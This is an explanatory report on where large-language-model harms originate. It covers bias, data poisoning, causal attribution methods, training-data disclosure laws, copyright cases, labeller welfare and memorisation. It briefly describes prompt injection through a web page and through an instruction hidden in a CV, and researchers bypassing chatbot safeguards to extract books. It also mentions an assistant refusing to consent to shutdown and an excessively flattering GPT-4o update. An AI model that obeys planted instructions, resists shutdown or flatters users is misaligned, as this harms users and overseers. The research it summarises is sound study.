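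*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) divides harms into five groups: pre-deployment, direct output, misuse, societal and systemic harms, and downstream applications. Bias appears in several of them. The perpetuation of historical biases is a training-data harm, demographic stereotyping is a direct-output harm, and discrimination in financial services is a downstream harm. A model could learn a prejudice from an old newspaper archive, repeat it in its output, and contribute to the refusal of a loan. Listing bias in each group helps someone looking for places to intervene, but anyone who adds up the entries would count the same problem three times. Unlike the 2021 DeepMind report, the scheme includes the exploitation of annotators.

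*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same five groups and describes them as the stages where harms originate. It treats the stages as interdependent, so a problem left unaddressed at one stage can resurface at the next. The paper focuses on who should answer for a harm, and it notes that a system keeps changing after release. The provider may update the model or its safety filters, and the company using it may change the instructions or document store. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

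These changes, along with training on users' conversations, make "before deployment" a less definite period. Suppose a chatbot invents a rumour and users discuss it with the chatbot. If the developer trains the next model on those conversations, a problem that arose in the old model's deployment becomes a problem in the new model's training data.

### Data as the source of a threat, its target or its carrier

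The stage at which a risk begins also does not show whether it came from an accident or an attack. A false medical claim enters the training set at collection whether someone included it by mistake or planted it deliberately.

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies threats by the role that data plays as well as by stage. Data is the source when the threat comes from defects in the data itself. The paper puts bias in this category, along with hallucination that results from incomplete, outdated or conflicting text, and both can arise without anyone intending them.

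Attackers may try to corrupt data or steal it. Data poisoning happens during pretraining or fine-tuning, when an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what the model learns. Prompt leakage happens after release, when an attacker gets the product to reveal its hidden instructions, which may be valuable to the company that wrote them.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues also describe data as a vector, or carrier, of attacks. A web page might contain an instruction for chatbots to recommend a particular product. If a chatbot looks up the page and follows the instruction, the attack has succeeded without changing the training data.

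The roles can overlap, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Poisoned text is first the result of an attack on the data and then the source of the model's bad answers. The distinction still matters for prevention. A filter that removes badly written pages may catch many honest mistakes, but a saboteur who knows about the filter can write a false page that passes it. Protecting against deliberate tampering also requires checking where text came from and who could have changed it.

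### Where causes enter in each risk area

The table below combines these schemes, using the six areas of the 2021 DeepMind report. Most of the first and last columns come from Weidinger and colleagues. The middle column relies more on Chen, Zhou and colleagues, who discuss how human feedback can distort a model. The entries are causes the researchers propose, and the number of entries does not indicate how much each contributes.

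| Risk area | Data collection and pretraining | Later training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Prejudiced or toxic text; too little text from some groups | Skewed feedback; toxicity reduction that disadvantages some groups | Use in decisions about jobs or credit |
| Information hazards | Private or dangerous information in the text | Personal information in fine-tuning data | Questions designed to extract information; leaks from document stores |
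| Misinformation | False or outdated text; an objective that does not measure truth | Rewards for a complete answer over an admission of ignorance | Misleading questions; false documents found through retrieval |
| Malicious uses | Text planted by an attacker | Poisoned fine-tuning examples | A user's harmful purpose; attempts to get round safeguards |
| Human-computer interaction | Training objectives behind conversational systems | Feedback that rewards flattery | Humanlike design, such as a gendered persona |
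| Automation, access and environment | Choice of languages; energy used in training | Poorly paid rating work | Number of users; price; replacement of workers |

Every area has possible causes in all three columns, so a label such as "data risk" or "deployment risk" can only describe where the main cause lies. Discrimination is strongly connected to the collected text, because the training objective rewards a model for reproducing the patterns in that text. Fraud is less strongly connected to it. A model must learn to write persuasive letters before it can help a fraudster, but honest businesses need the same skill, and the harmful purpose comes from the fraudster.

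The stages involve different people. The developer usually controls pretraining, and either the developer or a customer may fine-tune the model. Deployment involves the company that builds the product and the people who use it.

### A hiring assistant, one stage at a time

Suppose an employer buys a language model to rank applicants for engineering jobs. The model reads each CV, writes a short assessment and gives a score. At first it is fair in the sense that two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and sex get the same score. We can now change one stage at a time, keeping the others the same.

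If the pretraining text contains many more stories about successful male engineers than female ones, the model may learn to associate engineering skill with men's names. It then gives the same CV a lower score when a woman's name is at the top, even though the employer's instructions are unchanged. The employer probably has no way of finding out what was in the pretraining text.

With the original text restored, the bias could come from fine-tuning. The employer might train the model on its own past decisions, in which it interviewed 30% of qualified men but only 15% of equally qualified women. The training loss would be lowest when the model reproduced these proportions, so if the model could tell applicants' sex from their CVs, it would learn to give the men a 0.30 probability of an interview and the women 0.15.

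The harm depends on how the employer uses those numbers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, all equally qualified. Under the old practice, the employer would have interviewed 150 men and 75 women, so a third of the interviews went to women. If it now sorts all 1,000 applicants by predicted probability and interviews the top 225, every interview goes to a man. Ranking applicants and cutting off the list turned the two-to-one gap in the hiring records into complete exclusion. Real CVs differ in many other ways, so the effect would usually be less extreme, but measuring the bias in a training set is still not enough to predict the harm.

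Preference data could lead a model to rank job candidates unfairly even without biased hiring records. Raters who compare two assessments of the same candidate might favour the one that treats a career break as a warning sign. The model would then learn to give lower scores to anyone with a gap in employment. Women take time off to care for children more often than men, so this rule would lower their scores more often, even if no rater considered an applicant's sex.

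The remaining changes come after training. The employer could add an instruction to look for people who resemble its current engineers, most of whom are men. The assistant could look up an old job description that demands ten years of uninterrupted work. An applicant could also hide an instruction in their CV for the model to rank them first. The ranking would then be unfair to all the other applicants, including men, and the attack would come through the data.

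Whether a biased ranking keeps someone from getting a job depends on how recruiters use it. If they read every CV and ignore the score, the ranking remains a hazard but doesn't affect who gets an interview. If they read only the top ten, applicants further down lose their chance of one.

A rejected applicant might get the same letter in all these cases. A coder using the MIT scheme would probably record most of them as discrimination that occurred after deployment. IBM's atlas separates them somewhat better: the pretraining text and the hiring records would count as data bias, the hidden sentence as prompt injection, and the recruiters' blind trust in the score as over-reliance.

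The employer could correct its instruction or replace the old job description in an afternoon. It can't rewrite the pretraining text, but it could limit that text's effect by removing names from the CVs before the model reads them. This might not work if other details reveal the applicant's sex.

Weidinger and colleagues describe an Amazon system for ranking CVs, which was not a large language model, that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Developers corrected its treatment of such terms, but it continued to favour men because the company's hiring history had favoured them. Amazon did not have enough data on successful female applicants to retrain the system, and it abandoned the project.

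## How researchers test whether training data caused a harm

In the hiring example we knew which stage was at fault, because we had changed it ourselves. A researcher who finds a real model giving women lower scores has to work backwards, and ask whether the model would have behaved differently if it had learned from other text. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of such a change as a difference:

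effect = average outcome with the changed training recipe − average outcome with the original recipe

The recipe is everything the developer controls, including the data, model design and training settings. The definition uses averages because two runs of the same recipe give slightly different models. Measuring the effect directly takes at least one more training run, which is far too expensive to repeat for every suspicious document. Researchers therefore also use three cheaper methods: counting, tracing and influence estimates. This section describes them before retraining, roughly in order of how much they can show about a cause.

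### Counting what the corpus contains

Counting requires a searchable training set and a set of questions for the model. The researcher counts how often each subject appears in the text, measures how the model behaves when asked about it, and calculates how closely the two are related. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy on factual questions rises strongly with how often the relevant names appear together in the pretraining text.

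A relationship between a count in the training data and a model's behaviour can mislead if a third factor, called a confounder, affects both. Suppose that for each of 200 medicines, a researcher checks whether the training text contains a web page with a false dose, then asks a chatbot for the dose. Common medicines have more false pages because people write more about them, but they also have many more correct ones. The chatbot could therefore be more accurate on the medicines with false pages, even if those pages cause some errors.

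| Medicines | Wrong answers where a false page exists | Wrong answers where none exists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 common | 12 of 80 (15%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 100 rare | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All 200 | 24 of 100 (24%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

Among both common and rare medicines, the chatbot's error rate is 10 percentage points higher when a false page exists. The totals in the bottom row misleadingly show a lower error rate with false pages, because most of the medicines that have them are common and the chatbot makes fewer mistakes on common medicines.

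Researchers can control for how common a medicine is by comparing medicines that are about equally common. In 2022, Yanai Elazar and colleagues adjusted for confounders to estimate how words appearing together in pretraining text affect a model's factual answers. However, adjustment only deals with the confounders researchers have thought of and measured. König and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot show that none is missing.

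Comparisons between published models have the same weakness. Newer models need less computing to reach a given test score, which could be due to better designs or to changes in training data. Over the same years, developers chose data that looked more like the tests, so release date is a confounder.

### Tracing an answer to matching text

Tracing starts from one answer and searches the training data for its wording. The best-known system is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

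1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, stays within one sentence and is not part of a longer match.
2. Multiply together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest results. These tend to be long or unusual. An answer of 450 tokens keeps at most 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
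4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

The system highlights the matching phrases in the answer and shows the documents they appear in alongside it. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because an index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the system can find a phrase the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

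In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the system returned ten documents with the same words. Deleting any one of them would probably not have changed the output, since the other nine would remain, along with any pages that said the same thing in different words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the output. A match is stronger evidence when a long, unusual passage appears in only one document, because the model is unlikely to have produced it by chance.

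Tracing can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Tracing would be difficult for much the same reason if a chatbot paraphrased a prejudiced article.

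### Estimating influence

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how one output would change if a training passage had slightly more weight. The inputs are the trained model, the output to be explained and a set of candidate passages. The result is a score for each passage:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

L(test) is the model's loss on the output, such as a harmful reply, and L(train) is its loss on the training passage. ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. H is the Hessian, a table describing how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to parameter changes that barely worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the training data. The ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. If that number is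 negative, giving the passage more weight in training lowers the loss on the reply, which makes the reply more likely.

If a model has a single parameter, the two gradients are 2 and 3, and the curvature is 6, then the influence is −2 × 3 / 6 = −1. Researchers estimate the effect of adding another copy of the passage by dividing the influence by the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, the loss on the reply falls by about 0.001. If the curvature were 0.6, the parameter would move further and the effect would be ten times larger.

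The Hessian of a 52-billion-parameter model has more than 10²¹ entries, too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it by treating the model's layers as independent and describing each with two much smaller matrices, which let them study models of that size at Anthropic. One output they examined was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages merely shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay.

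Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so removing a handful of documents would probably not remove a typical behaviour. They found that passages had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question.

These results depend on scores that may not predict the effect of retraining, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and many parameter settings can be about equally good. The team also searched only part of the pretraining text and left out fine-tuning.

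Researchers usually check estimates of training data's influence by removing random portions of the data, retraining the model each time, and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. They report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the changes in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guesses. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence function estimates performed poorly in most settings. The researchers blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

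A newer method, MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), does much better by working backwards through every step of the actual training run instead of relying on the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while existing methods did no better than random guessing. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the predictions apply to one particular run. Success with random removals also does not guarantee success when someone deletes every document on a topic, which is a larger and more systematic change.

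MAGIC has to replay training separately for each output. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by measuring combinations of outputs in each replay and estimating the individual scores from them. Their language model had 92 million parameters, far fewer than the largest systems have.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimates that need less computation differently. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the cases where only the model trained with those sentences had learned it. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those they had removed.

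| What the model learned | Best share of the top ten that came from the removed text |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (certain quantity words after "there") | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Correct word order in questions | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" matching the subject | 30% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | 35% |

A keyword search found the right sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time, but did worse than the best influence estimate on facts. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Some of these may not be mistakes, since a model can learn something useful about Paris from such a sentence. But anyone using the influence scores to decide which documents to delete, or whom to blame, would need to check them by retraining the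 model.

### Retraining with and without the text

In a retraining experiment, the researcher uses a rule to find the text suspected of causing the harm, then trains one model on the full training set and another on the same set without that text. The researcher keeps the other settings the same and gives both models the same test. A reliable difference between their results is evidence that the text caused it, at least for that training setup.

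The rule will usually miss some of the text, and the results need careful interpretation even when it works. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a set of 5.6 billion tokens and another on the same set without the sentences behind facts the first model had learned. On 601 facts with enough support in the full set, accuracy was 18.8% for the first model and 15.1% for the second, a net loss of only about 22 facts. But the second model did not know 52 of the facts that the first knew, so it must have gained about 30 others. They explain that removing sentences about Warsaw also removed it as a tempting wrong answer, so the second model could choose Prague as the Czech capital. An average over many questions can therefore hide large effects in both directions. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since the team trained each model only once.

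Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that scores from repeated runs of the same one-billion-parameter recipe could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. At that upper limit, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a 3-point fall in a harmful behaviour after cleaning the data might be due to chance. Training three models on each side reduces the figure to about 1.6 points but takes three times as many training runs.

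Retraining takes a lot of computing even for tiny models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), by William Dai and colleagues, used retraining to check influence estimates for grammar. This took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors, or about eight months on a single one. The training sets had at most around 100 million tokens, while the training mix for Olmo 3 had 5.9 trillion.

Researchers can save money by running many experiments in a single training run. They randomly choose which of several hundred similar documents to include, then compare the model's behaviour on the included and excluded ones. Random selection controls for confounders, but the documents all change the same parameters, so one may affect the model's behaviour on another. König and colleagues consider this interference a central threat to such designs. Fine-tuning a finished model on the suspect text also saves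 money, but it may not show the effect of pretraining on that text. Fine-tuning often repeats the same examples many times, so it tends to exaggerate how much private text a model would reveal after pretraining.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause when several changes produce the harm together. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering. The company said that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Testing every combination of three changes takes eight models, and testing every combination of ten would take 1,024.

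### Whether small models predict large ones

Most researchers can retrain only small models, and large developers also use them to choose data. There is fairly good evidence that small models' results predict those of larger ones on ordinary test scores. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models on ten sets of text and found that the sets that lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model generally also lowered that of a 760-million-parameter one. The small models used 175 times less computing. On some tests, their losses were informative even though their answers were no better than guesses. The match was weaker for the smallest models on two question-answering tests.

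Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 training sets at 14 model sizes and released the 1,050 resulting models publicly. They used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two training sets would produce the better model at one billion parameters. These predictions were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from curves fitted to several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computing. Results on some tests, such as one on social situations, were hard to predict at any size.

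Training settings can also reverse which dataset appears better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a version that had more duplicates removed. The original produced a better small model at one learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, but a worse one at a slightly higher rate. They recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 training sets, this raised the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of carefully tuned one-billion-parameter models to more than 0.95.

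Some effects of training data change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating a Wikipedia-based text 36 times gave a 35-million-parameter model a lower loss than repeating it 24 times, but 24 repetitions were better for an 80-million-parameter model. A harm that depends on repeated text could therefore look quite different in a model only about twice as large.

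The target models in these studies had at most about a billion parameters, and the researchers measured loss or accuracy, not harm. The same methods may not predict how often a far larger model deceives a user. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that some abilities appear only in large models. An experiment on a small model cannot show which data causes a behaviour that the model never produces. Small experiments are more convincing when the effect is visible at several model sizes and changes steadily between them.

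### What outsiders can test

Anyone can use all four methods on a fully open model such as Olmo 3, if they can pay for the computing. Many other models have open weights, so people can download the parameters but usually not the training data. Users of a closed model can typically see only its output.

| Method | Fully open model | Open weights, secret data | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Search the actual training set | Search a similar public corpus | Search a similar public corpus |
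| Tracing | Match against the actual training set | Match against public text | Match against public text |
| Influence | Score actual training passages | Score public passages that may not have been in the training set | Not possible without the parameters |
| Retraining | Change the data and repeat the recipe | Fine-tune the model, or train a substitute | Train a substitute |

Searching a public corpus can turn up pages that plausibly explain a harm, but the developer may have filtered those pages out before training. Outsiders sometimes try to address this with membership inference, which uses the model's predictions to guess whether a document was in its training set. A low loss, meaning that the model predicts the document well, is weak evidence because the model may have seen quotations from it, or the text may simply be predictable. König and colleagues cite work arguing that the method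 cannot validly establish what was in the data. Getting a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage is much better evidence, but most training text is never reproduced this way.

Outsiders can gather good evidence that a closed model causes harm. For example, they can show discrimination by submitting the same CV under different names, but this test can't show which stage of the model's development caused it.

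Better documentation would narrow down the possible causes of a harm. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they would discourage. A datasheet might show that a corpus has little text in Javanese, for example, but it doesn't list every document.

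Developers that keep their training data secret can still run these tests themselves. Liu and colleagues note that any provider with access to its full training data could offer OLMoTrace. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and make them available to investigators on request. Before searching trillions of training tokens, investigators could then at least check whether a bad answer came from a document the system had just looked up.

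### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline" of information. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025).

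Training data summaries like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra can't support any of the four tests, which require the text itself or at least a way to search it. The summaries mainly help researchers choose a public corpus that resembles the secret one, but this is difficult when companies leave out the proportions.

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers of generative AI systems made available since January 2022 to post high-level summaries with 12 types of information about their datasets. In a commentary that month, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) called the law "modest on its face" and noted that the state had not yet enforced it.

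Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn California's training-data transparency law (AB 2013) three days before it took effect. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law during the case, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief in favour of disclosure in July (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At that point the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected a ruling later in the year and listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

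## Harms from collecting, labelling and memorising data

The tests in the last section all examine a model, but people can have grievances before any model exists. Examples are a novelist whose book a company copied without asking and a worker who spends the day reading descriptions of abuse so that a filter can learn to recognise them. Weidinger and colleagues left most harms of this kind out of their 2021 report, while Chen and colleagues put them in a separate group in *LLM Harms*.

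### Consent on the web

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically. A website's owner can post a file named robots.txt asking that all crawlers, or only named ones, stay off the site. The major search engines respect this convention, which dates from the 1990s, although no law requires it. Terms of service can also forbid particular uses, such as training a model, but most crawlers ignore them.

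Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited both in *Consent in Crisis*, a study for the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. They drew sites from three public training sets built on Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), choosing about 3,950 of those that supplied the most text and another 10,000 at random. They then used archived copies from January 2016 to April 2024 to track how each site's rules changed.

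In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three sets came from sites that completely shut out at least one of seven organisations' crawlers. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sites it went from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites from 3% to nearly 45%. The jump came right after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that owners could block. Owners did not treat all crawlers alike:

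| Crawler | Share of text from C4's largest sites that was off limits, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

A site counts as restricted if it blocks any one of the seven, so the headline figures overstate how much data a particular company lost access to. They also miss the many sites that object only in their terms of service, which covered 45–55% of tokens. Sites' terms and their crawler rules often contradicted each other. Restrictions are probably more common now than in 2024, because Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025.

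These restrictions don't affect text that developers already have. The C4 dataset comes from a crawl in April 2019, so existing copies still include the pages of a newspaper that closed its site to crawlers in 2024. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the earlier lack of restrictions as consent, which seems right, since few site owners in 2019 could have known what uses they needed to refuse. The system also often gives the choice to the wrong person. A forum's operator decides whether crawlers may read the forum, while the people who wrote the posts, and the people the posts are about, have no say. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar point about privacy, noting that someone's details can end up in a training set because somebody else put them online.

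### Copyright rulings up to late 2026

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and in the AI cases they have focused on whether the new use has a different purpose from the original work and whether it damages the market for that work.

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*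 (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. Some other authors or publishers opted out and are still suing.

The settlement arose from Anthropic's liability for how it got and kept the books, not for training on them. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought the same books and trained on them would owe the authors nothing.

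Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on much narrower grounds. The plaintiffs had brought too little evidence that Meta's model hurt the market for their books. He suggested that better-prepared authors could often win by showing that a model floods the market with competing works, an argument lawyers call market dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both decisions depended on the evidence in the particular case. A month before the rulings, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

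The first American appeals ruling on AI training went against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine, and its contractors used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the material for a very similar purpose.

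Ross's engine only returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no new text. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) contrasts the case with the dozens of suits about generative AI, and the judges also stressed the difference. Lawyers still expect to test the judges' reasoning in those suits almost immediately (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The ruling may matter most where a chatbot does the same job as its sources. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about today's news is a closer substitute for a newspaper than a general assistant is for a novel.

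That question is now before a federal judge in New York, in lawsuits that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In early November 2026 the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a decision on whether the case can end without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has told the judge that training should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers reply that the companies want freedom to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

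The European Union has no general fair use rule. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work can copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, for example in a machine-readable form. A robots.txt file may therefore have legal force in the EU that it lacks in the United States.

A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google over Gemini's use of its news articles, in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's top court (Deccan Chronicle's *Google Gemini May Break Press Copyright Rules* (2026)). The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on the articles, and called the questions about training hypothetical. He still discussed them. He thought that training involves copying, but that under the text and data mining exception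 it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably prejudice their owners.

The EU court adviser took a stricter view of retrieval than of training. In his view, when Gemini looks up an article to answer a question, it makes online use of a press publication, and EU law gives publishers a separate right over such uses. EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) notes that the opinion is not binding and the judges have yet to rule. If they follow it, a company could lawfully train a model on an article but break the law by retrieving the same article to answer a question, so a publisher's lawyers would need to know which had happened.

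### The people who read the worst of it

Filters for violent or abusive text need labelled examples, so people have to read and label such text. In January 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had contracted this work to Sama, whose employees in Kenya labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama charged OpenAI $12.50. Some described lasting psychological effects. Their labels helped train a detector that kept such text out of ChatGPT's answers.

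The labelling arrangement protected users from toxic text partly by exposing labellers to it. A developer that collected less of this text would need fewer labels, but a model that has never seen abuse may be worse at recognising it.

Models now do some of this labelling, and some of the human work has shifted to better-paid workers, such as the experienced professionals who helped create training material for GPT-6 Astra. But workers have continued to complain. In September 2025, *The Guardian* interviewed people in the United States who rated Gemini's answers for a Google contractor. Their pay started at $16 an hour, and they described shrinking time limits and distressing material that arrived without warning. By comparison, Longpre and colleagues paid the annotators in their audit $25–30 an hour to label websites.

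Most of the evidence comes from journalism and workers' own accounts. Developers hire workers through contractors, who often require secrecy, so there are no reliable figures for how many people do this work or what they typically earn.

### Why models memorise

A model can lower its training loss on most text by learning general patterns. But no general pattern predicts the digits of someone's phone number, so the model can lower its loss on them only by memorising them.

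In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model can leak memorised training data. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of text, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and, with OpenAI's help, checked them against the training data. Of these, 604 were word-for-word copies. Thirty-two contained contact details, about half of which belonged to private individuals. The DeepMind taxonomy lists privacy leaks as an observed risk mainly because of this study.

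Carlini's group followed up in 2022 with a more systematic measurement. They gave models the beginning of a training passage and counted it as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. Three things raised the rate:

- Repetition. The more copies of a passage the training set held, the more likely the model was to reproduce it.
- Model size. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points.
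- Prompt length. With 50 tokens of the passage to go on, a six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test passages. With 450 tokens it completed 65%.

The same model reproduces more memorised text when the prompt is longer, because many documents share a short opening and a longer one better identifies the document. Tests with short prompts therefore underestimate how much the model has memorised. The percentages come from a sample that the researchers had filled with repeated passages. They estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of the whole training set.

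These models are small and old. Work since then has mostly asked how far the finding extends to whole books and to commercial products.

### Whole books

In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested open-weight models on passages from books. They calculated the probability that a model would reproduce a passage, rather than just checking whether it did. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 has a 0.5% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). To have a 50% chance, it must average about 0.986 per token. General skill at predicting English prose produces much lower averages, so a high probability of reproducing a passage is strong evidence that the model has memorised it.

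Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met the 50% threshold on 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. Cooper and colleagues later got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly the entire book from its first few words. For most books, the share that met the threshold was much lower. It was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The difference is probably due to popularity, since a popular book appears on the web in many copies, extracts and quotations. Because the results vary so much between books, an average would be of very little use in assessing any one author's claim.

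Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book four chatbots current in 2025 would output nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost 96% of a book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4%, but this doesn't show that it memorised less, because a model that refuses to recite a book may have memorised just as much as one that complies. The developers have since replaced all four models, and the results may not apply to their successors.

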